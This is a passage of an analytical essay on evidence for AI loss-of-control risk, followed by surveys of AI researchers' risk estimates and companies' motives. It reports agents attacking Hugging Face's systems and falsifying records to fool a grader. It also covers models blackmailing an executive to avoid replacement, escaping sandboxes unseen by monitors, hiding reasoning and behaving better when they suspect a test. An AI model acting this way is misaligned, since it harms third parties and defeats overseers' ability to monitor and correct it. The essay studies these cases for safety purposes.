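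OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and it included several things that people who fear losing control of AI had predicted. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They gathered passwords, information and access, which are useful for almost any goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. Many recognized that what they were doing was wrong. One held back because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its task, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

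The agents also tried to conceal what they had done. Wijk and colleagues examined agents' records and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with them, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. These attempts were small and easy to spot. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, not a person, and they made little effort to disguise their chains of thought.

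Critics put more weight on the set-up. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the 17,600 agent actions recovered after the attack "do not make a rogue AI", and that people should distinguish what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. OpenAI had given models trained to be persistent a hacking test that included many impossible tasks, and had removed most of the usual restraints, so something was likely to go wrong.

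LeCun's version of this criticism is that the agents did exactly what people had asked. That is wrong about their instructions, which explicitly ruled out other routes, but closer to the truth about their training. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded it. This explanation doesn't remove the worry, because Christiano warns about systems that pursue their reward at the expense of their instructions. It does suggest that developers could reduce the problem by rewarding different behaviour.

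Unlike the agents in the theory, which cared only about their own scores, these agents sacrificed their scores for strangers. OpenAI thinks that they learned to collaborate from being trained to work in teams, and that they then picked up goals from one another without checking where the goals came from. I. J. Good and Bostrom imagined a single powerful machine, but here a bad idea could spread among many agents, and testing them one at a time would not have revealed that.

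Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote about the attack, "Clearly unethical. We won't". Refusals like this and the 100-fold reduction are the best evidence for the view that developers can solve the problem through engineering. But the number of agents also matters. If 10% of 20,000 unrestrained agents would attack a computer system they should leave alone, a 100-fold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 2,000 to 20, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

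Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves during their investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

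### Similar incidents elsewhere

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, has had one in its own testing. Incidents in tests can show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but not how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

Anthropic at first interpreted its own incidents much as the critics do. In a letter to the US Congress, it described them as a consequence of "the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from the letter and that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better.

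The letter treated two compatible explanations as alternatives. A badly configured test can explain how a model reached a real company's computers, but not why it then attacked them. The model may have attacked innocently, if the configuration led it to think that the company was part of the exercise. Reading its reasoning can show whether it noticed that the target was real, as some of the OpenAI agents plainly did.

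### Staged temptations

Researchers can also put a model in an invented situation where it could benefit from harmful behaviour, and count how often it behaves that way. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, the model worked for a fictional company, had access to its email and was given a goal such as promoting American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair.

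In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80% and DeepSeek-R1 79%. Some models tried blackmail when they faced only a conflict of goals or only the threat of replacement. Telling the models not to behave this way made blackmail much less common but did not stop it.

People who fear loss of control saw this as confirming the off-switch argument, since the models' reasoning often described blackmail as the best way to keep pursuing their goal. Critics objected that the scenario made blackmail the obvious next step. The researchers had put the affair and the threat in the same small set of emails and made sure that gentler options would not work. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

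A rate of 96% in such a scenario shows that training had not made the models reliably refuse to blackmail, which matters if a real situation ever resembles the story. It does not show how often a model would blackmail anyone in practice. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report based partly on interviews with experts, found no consensus among specialists on whether tests that stage a temptation provide meaningful evidence.

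#### Successive Claude models

More recent tests show that a developer can reduce such behaviour quickly. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often they use passwords or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

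This strongly supports the critics. A more capable model misbehaved about a thirteenth as often as its predecessor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models become more inclined to escape as they become more capable. But newer models do not always behave better. In tests of whether Claude models would continue sabotage already under way, AISI found that Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to produce output that misrepresented its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these faults.

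The 3.1% figure doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it had better habits or because it suspected a test. Its outputs mentioned possibly being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

### Models that suspect a test

In 96% of runs in a separate pre-release test by AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网, a Chinese news site that reported AISI's findings. OpenAI has the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes how the company supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using other AI agents to look for misbehaviour.

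A model may consider that a situation could be a test without behaving differently because of it, just as a careful person would report a suspicious email even if it might be a security exercise. But there is some evidence that the model's conclusion affects its behavior. Lynch and colleagues sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what it had written about the scenario. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so belief may not explain the whole gap.

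A low average rate of misbehavior can be almost uninformative if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. An overall misbehavior rate of 3.1% would then mean that it misbehaved in about 78% of the remaining runs. The real figures come from different tests, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the average alone cannot rule it out.

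### Whether monitors can still see what models are doing

Developers don't have to trust a model if they can monitor it. They usually have another AI read its actions, its chain of thought or both, and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's December 2026 technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, calls a model monitorable to the extent that such a system can catch it doing something undesirable. The report finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

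A monitor that reads chains of thought is useful only if the model needs to write its thoughts down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. The best earlier model solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that would take about 40 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

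AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, even though AISI tested a version without the usual safeguards. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

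These results show what the models can do, because the models were following instructions. Anthropic's sandbox results come closer to measuring what models are inclined to do. Both sets of results are consistent with Mills's (2026) remark in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

Multiplying the rate at which a model takes a forbidden opening, as measured by Anthropic, by the rate at which it evades the monitor, as measured by AISI, gives a rough chance of an unnoticed escape. The result is only an illustration, because the rates come from different experiments. For Mythos 5 the chance would be at most about 0.39 × 0.15, or 5.9%, if it was like the earlier models in AISI's test. For Mythos 5.2 it would be 0.031 × 0.45, or 1.4%, making the newer model about four times as safe even though it is much better at evading monitors.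 But that improvement would disappear if Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested had hidden most of its bad behaviour, and it actually took forbidden openings 13% of the time instead of 3.1%. A hidden factor of four is plausible, since the gap in the blackmail experiment was more than eightfold.

The trend also weakens OpenAI's reassurance that its monitors would have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the agents wrote down what they were planning. OpenAI has since found that agents write noticeably less when they know they are being monitored, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is significantly harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Astra agents have tried to tamper with their own records and to weaken the monitoring of OpenAI's internal work. In these cases the agents were still open about it in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any agent had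 successfully altered its chain of thought.

Critics can reply that monitoring still works best against the most worrying plans. The break-in took days and an enormous amount of written reasoning, and nobody has shown that a model could organise something similar without writing out its reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nevertheless calls oversight "ever more critical", because alignment is unsolved. The institute considers monitors useful for now, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide, but sees no sign that systems will stop becoming harder to monitor without intervention.

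### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much harm in secret, and that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to be very harmful. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does. If a model did, Anthropic judges that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

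That last phrase is much weaker than the others, so the conclusion depends heavily on the models lacking either the ability or the inclination to do serious harm. The report lists reasons it might be wrong about both. Models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, their abilities might increase suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than anyone has noticed.

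In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Non-public examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

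METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks.

Both sides can cite this review. A critic can say that independent experts examined one of the most capable developers and agreed that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which counts against the view that the models of mid-2026 could cause a disaster. But a risk that is low because a model is not capable enough will rise as models improve, unless something else improves with them. With time horizons doubling every few months, METR's assessment will soon be out of date. The review would have been far more reassuring if METR had found that the risk was low because the models were demonstrably well aligned, or because the safeguards would hold against a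 much more capable model.

### What would tell the two readings apart

The disagreement has lasted partly because both readings predict much of what has happened so far. Whether misbehaviour is a collection of engineering faults or an early form of something worse, developers should be able to fix the cases they can see. Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game companies' alignment tests.

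A fair experiment would use situations the developer had not trained for. OpenAI now rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible. Outsiders could give the retrained agents other reasons to overstep, such as a colleague who offers forbidden access or a deadline they cannot meet honestly. If the engineering view is right, bad behaviour should fall in these cases too. If it falls only in the kinds of task OpenAI trained on, and returns in new ones as models become more capable, the warnings look much stronger.

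Developers could also compare tests with real use by searching records of ordinary work for the behaviour they measure in tests, with the same safeguards in both. If the behaviour were equally common in both, models' suspicion that they are being tested would matter less than it now seems to. If models behaved well in tests but worse in ordinary work, developers could not take any test result at face value.

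The most telling evidence would be a model resisting correction when resisting would not help it do its task. The Hugging Face agents did not clearly do this. When they lost access, some that were still running waited for it to return, and one told the others not to bother. But nobody has established how far they would have gone. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after any such incident, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's remedy deals with the cause. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither question, and METR expects that a full one could take months.

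Even good test results would not rule out rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves perfectly in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about one run in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million perfect runs, in conditions that the model could not distinguish from real work.

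## How many AI researchers share the concern

Tests of current models cannot show how likely a catastrophe is, so both sides also cite what AI researchers in general believe. People who are worried often say that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparable, while people who are not worried often say that only 3% of researchers worry most about extinction. Both figures can be right, because the first is a probability and the second is a share of researchers.

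### The main surveys

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The 3% comes from University College London (UCL), where O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly selected people with AI papers on a preprint server.

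Two more recent polls covered smaller groups. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders surveyed the attendees. In May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers.

| Who answered | When | Response rate | Question | Result |
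|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | October 2023 | 15% | Probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 4,260 authors of AI papers on a preprint server | June and July 2024 | 7.6% | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Invited guests who let the organisers publish their answers | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
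| Forecasting panel | May and June 2026 | Standing panel | Probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Median expert 62%, median superforecaster 70% |

The two percentages in the response column include everyone who began the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed answers from only 4.3% of the people they contacted, and 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted reached the last question of its survey.

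Both large surveys are old by the standards of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues published their analysis in March 2026, but their respondents answered in the summer of 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, replied that the results "should be out soon". They do not seem to have appeared since.

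Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The figure is of little use because Sandle does not describe the sample. Such a majority would be unremarkable at a meeting of safety leaders, but it might be a real change among authors at the main AI conferences, who disagreed in 2023 about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

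#### Specialists and panels

The forecasting panel's high numbers are estimates for disasters that could fall far short of extinction. An accident that killed 50 people would be less deadly than the crash of a full airliner, and the botnet that Amodei describes could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone. A forecaster could put the chance at 62% by the end of 2050 and still think superintelligence will never exist. If the chance were the same every year, 62% would mean just under 4% a year.

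A similar caution applies to a study of 272 international experts that MIT Sloan describes. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise their own. MIT Sloan reports that the experts put catastrophic risks from AI "far above standard tolerability thresholds". These thresholds are often very low. British safety regulators, for example, treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public. A 1% chance over five years of a catastrophe that killed everybody would be about 20 times that rate. An expert can therefore think a catastrophe very unlikely and still find the risk intolerable.

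The safety leaders gave by far the highest estimates of extinction or disempowerment, but people who think AI disaster is likely are much more inclined to make a career of preventing it. One commenter on the results complained of an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas and had given them memos to read in advance. The poll is more useful as evidence of how the safety leaders differ from Yudkowsky and Soares, since half the leaders put the chance of extinction or disempowerment this century at 25% or less.

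### What the 5% means

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people who answered. In the 2023 survey, the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

Suppose ten researchers give probabilities of 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The mean is 16.2%, but the median is only 5%. The two highest answers make up about three-quarters of the total. If the researcher who said 80% had skipped the survey, the mean would have been 9.1% and the median would still have been 5%.

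The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which respondent to believe and gives each an equal chance of being right, but it depends heavily on a few people's answers and doesn't measure how common concern is. The best measure of that is the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace and colleagues found that this share was between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the wording of the question.

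Many of the researchers who share this concern are still optimistic about AI. In the same survey, 68.3% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a survey of 2,352 scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, the largest group (40.9%) similarly saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

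#### How firm the number is

AI Impacts randomly split respondents into three groups for the extinction question. It asked the first group how likely AI advances were to ever cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, the second how likely they were to do so within the next 100 years, and the third how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome.

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median answer was 10% for the question about control and 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but large groups chosen at random should have had similar opinions. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between medians of 5% and 10% is therefore too small to base an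 argument on.

It is also unclear which disaster the respondents had in mind, and AI Impacts lists this among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and Grace's impression is that AI researchers are often more concerned about those. A headline that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates their answers, because "severe disempowerment" might leave billions of people alive.

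The 5% figure has also been stable. It was the median in 2016, and the medians in 2022 and 2023 were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Over the same period, researchers brought forward their forecast of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave even odds of this happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023. If the danger comes partly from having too little time to prepare, as Christiano and others believe, the 13-year shift between the last two surveys should have raised the estimates. Researchers may have thought timing made no difference, or many may have answered "5%" to mean that the outcome is unlikely but they can't rule it out.

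An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) supports the second explanation. They told people the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to give the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. An estimate of 5%, reduced by that factor, would be about 1 in 20 million.

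AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant anything so small. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to write a tiny number. This is a good defense of the AI researchers' answers, and the experiment's result may not be repeatable. But if a change in format can move answers by a factor of a million, some people's stated probabilities have little basis.

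### Whether worried people were likelier to answer

About 17,000 of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. When Grace (2024) summarised the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly objected that researchers who are not very worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

Nonresponse could greatly change this result. If none of the people who did not respond would have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, the share who did would fall from 38% of respondents to about 6% of everyone contacted. If they were half as likely as respondents to do so, the share would be about 22%, and more than a fifth of the researchers publishing at these venues would still see a substantial chance of disaster.

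To limit this bias, AI Impacts mentioned only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation, paid people to take part, and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. In a review of 199 surveys, the median response rate was 26%, but rates near 10% were normal for mailings this large.

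The organisers' strongest evidence comes from asking respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. The median among those who answered "a little" or "very little" was also 5%. These people had at most discussed the subject a few times, so fear of AI can hardly have been their reason for taking part. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest, too few to have produced the result alone.

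This comparison is good evidence that respondents who were already very worried did not inflate the median. It also makes the median less impressive, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as everybody else. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so thinking about the question does not seem to remove the concern.

Some of the remaining biases skew the results in opposite directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

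Self-selection is at least as serious a problem for the UCL survey, which didn't pay respondents, was available only in English, and had about half the response rate. Its questions about the ethics and social effects of AI might have especially attracted people who are tired of hearing about extinction, though nobody knows whether they did. Critics who reject the 5% figure because of who answered should be equally doubtful about the 3% figure.

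### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined AI Impacts' 2023 survey invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that asked people to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, an assumption that not every researcher accepts.

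That assumption can inflate a result. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will build such a machine, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if someone does. The researcher's overall probability of catastrophe is 2%, but a newspaper might report 10%.

However, the best-known figures come from questions about "future AI advances" or future AI systems, which did not assume that the machine would exist. The median answers to those questions were 5% or 10%. A separate question that did make this assumption had a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. Dietterich's complaint is fair for that question but does not apply to the others.

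He also complains more broadly that the survey encourages people to take extinction seriously by asking about it at all. AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. That order probably reduced the effect without removing it, since asking for the probability of extinction still suggests that it is worth estimating.

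Dietterich's refusal is an example of self-selection. If many people who disliked the questions did the same, the survey underrepresents them, even if the organisers worded the invitation carefully. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 answered, and two said they opposed what such research might lead to, such as more support for slowing AI. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

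O'Donovan and colleagues object instead that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that reducing their views to a probability hides how uncertain and varied those views are. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but defends collecting them, because the survey disproves the earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and because governments have to act on guesses about AI whether or not anyone writes them down.

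### Why an open question gives a different picture

The UCL survey asked researchers to name their main worry in their own words, which avoided leading them. A researcher sorted the 3,718 answers into categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who worked on the survey, concludes that it "suggests not". The answers don't support a conclusion that strong, because each person could name only one main worry. If 100 researchers all thought that misinformation was certain to get worse and that extinction had a 5% chance, all 100 might name misinformation as their greatest worry. But they would all give 5%, a figure that alarms people, if asked for the probability of extinction.

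The results also depend on how the answers were categorized. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, at 4.0% of answers. It includes, for example, a worry about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is "aligned with our interests". Some of these respondents may have had loss of control in mind. Together, the two categories make up about 7% of answers, roughly as many as jobs. Some worries about malicious use might also concern engineered diseases that could kill millions, though one respondent in that category wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

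On other questions, the two surveys' results are closer than their headline findings. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents said six scenarios warranted "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Researchers given a list of harms by O’Donovan and colleagues most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, which is compatible with AI Impacts' finding that most researchers were optimists who did not rule out disaster.

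An open-ended question is better for finding out what researchers think about most. O'Donovan and colleagues have shown that few were preoccupied with extinction in 2024, but answers to such a question are a poor measure of how dangerous researchers think AI is.

### Whether unworried researchers know the argument

Researchers who are unworried may have examined the case for worry and found it weak, or they may never have come across it. Severin Field, who later conducted the interviews about self-improvement, tested the second explanation by asking 111 AI experts whether they knew some basic ideas from AI safety.

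Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) reports that only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, a central part of the argument that people will lose control of a superintelligence. Field also found that the experts least familiar with such ideas tended to be the least concerned.

The finding is a good reason not to assume that every unworried researcher has rejected the argument. A specialist in computer vision may know a great deal about AI but have thought no more about off switches than a chemist has. But people can understand instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Anyone who has heard Russell's example of the robot that can't fetch coffee if it's dead has understood the main point.

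Unfamiliarity with the term "instrumental convergence" also cannot explain the whole disagreement. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 57% of the experts agreed without having heard of the term. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had thought hard about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates than those who had not. The gap should have been far larger if learning the argument turned most sceptics into pessimists.

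LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor know the argument well and disagree with it. A better test of Field's explanation would be to teach the argument, along with the best replies, to a random half of a group of unworried researchers and see whether their estimates changed.

### Whether AI experts can forecast a catastrophe

AI researchers have not been good at forecasting even their own field. Grace and colleagues warn that the people they surveyed are experts in research, not prediction, and the answers support this warning because they varied with the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which machines had a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task, the answers put it 17 years away. When it named some years and asked for the probability by each, the answers put the 50% chance 34 years away. Changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the date from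 2047 to 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

The forecasts for mathematics have already proved too slow. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later.

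People who expected much faster progress have done better, though they were wrong in the other direction. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that the progress they could measure was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By July 2026 they had raised this to about 75%. They graded their own work, but a forecast a third too fast is much closer than one off by a factor of nine.

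Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, so they are not an obvious substitute for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact during the nine months to spring 2026. In a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

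Knowing how a model works helps answer some parts of the question, such as whether training can reliably instil a goal. It helps much less in predicting whether a government would shut down a dangerous system, whether rival companies would keep an agreement, or how quickly hospitals could respond to an engineered disease. Superforecasters may be better than AI researchers on those parts and worse on the technical ones, so there is no automatic reason to prefer either group's estimate.

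It is unclear whether the people closest to the technology judge it best. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the UCL team as finding support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that people further from research are more confident about what it will achieve. In Field's interviews, though, academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at frontier developers did. Both groups do research, but the developers' staff see the most capable models first.

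Waiting will not show who was right about extinction either. If one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 10%, they are giving survival a 99% and a 90% chance, so survival would favour the first forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If people do not survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to test, which makes the Forecasting Research Institute's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage more useful than it first appears. But someone who predicts accidents well could still be wrong about whether a superintelligence would escape control.

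How much risk is acceptable is a separate question, and AI researchers have no special authority on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of national security professionals, including former senior US officials and retired military commanders. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the survey, so the choice of questions deserves the same scrutiny that Dietterich gave to the AI Impacts questions. But respondents had to compare a risk with what they would gain by taking it, and a probability alone does not show whether a risk is worth taking.

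## Whether commercial interest explains the companies' warnings

The heads of AI companies know more than almost anyone about what unreleased models can do, but they also make money from AI. In September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* asked what they had to gain by calling their own products dangerous. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators suggested public favour, influence over the rules for AI, and a better reception on the stock market.

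Critics who call the warnings self-serving may suspect that they advertise how powerful the product is, invite rules that burden rivals, or win trust that the companies' conduct does not earn. These suspicions can conflict. For example, a company that lobbies for weak rules is probably not trying to burden its competitors with strict ones.

### What a motive can show

If a company has a commercial interest in warning about superintelligence, that is a reason to check the warning against independent evidence before acting on it. The interest does not show that the warning is false.

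Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and that an impartial expert would warn you 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The expert's warning should raise your estimate to about 31%. A company leader who profits from warning you might do so 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, so the leader's warning should raise your estimate only to about 14%. If the leader would warn you whether or not the danger were real, your estimate should stay at 10%. The profit motive is a reason to give the warning less weight, but not a reason to think the danger is less likely than you did before hearing it.

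Commercial interest is a reason to discount only the claims that people have to take on trust, such as Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents, since he did not show how he reached it. Readers can check the arithmetic of the off switch themselves, whoever presents it.

### Warnings as advertising

Warning that a product might end civilisation can help sell it by making it sound powerful. Quartz allowed that Amodei's January essay might be sincere but called its timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated an extension for its Claude chatbot the same day. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic updates its software so often that an essay published on almost any day would coincide with an update.

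The stock market listing is better evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion while Amodei warned the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety complains that the company warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage. The warnings and the pitch to investors both depend on the belief that AI will be extremely capable, so Anthropic profits from that belief. But someone who sincerely thought AI was both valuable and dangerous would also say both things.

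Anthropic also planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Companies can face lawsuits if they hide a risk from investors, so their lawyers tend to list every possible risk. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders are worried, but it also seems unlikely to be a sales pitch.

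Advertising might help explain when companies publicise fears about AI, but it does not explain well which leaders have those fears. If warnings were mainly advertising, everyone who sells AI would probably issue them. Huang and Zuckerberg have as much to gain as Amodei from making AI seem powerful, yet they rarely talk about extinction, and Huang complains that such talk scares investors away. Altman sounded calmest in mid-2025, a few months after he announced the Stargate data centres.

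Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suspects a different commercial benefit. She told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as military AI that already helps to kill people. Her view fits some of the companies' publicity, though Amodei's January essay discussed surveillance and automated armies at length.

In response, the companies cite their own actions. Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI told the AP that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

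### Rules that burden rivals

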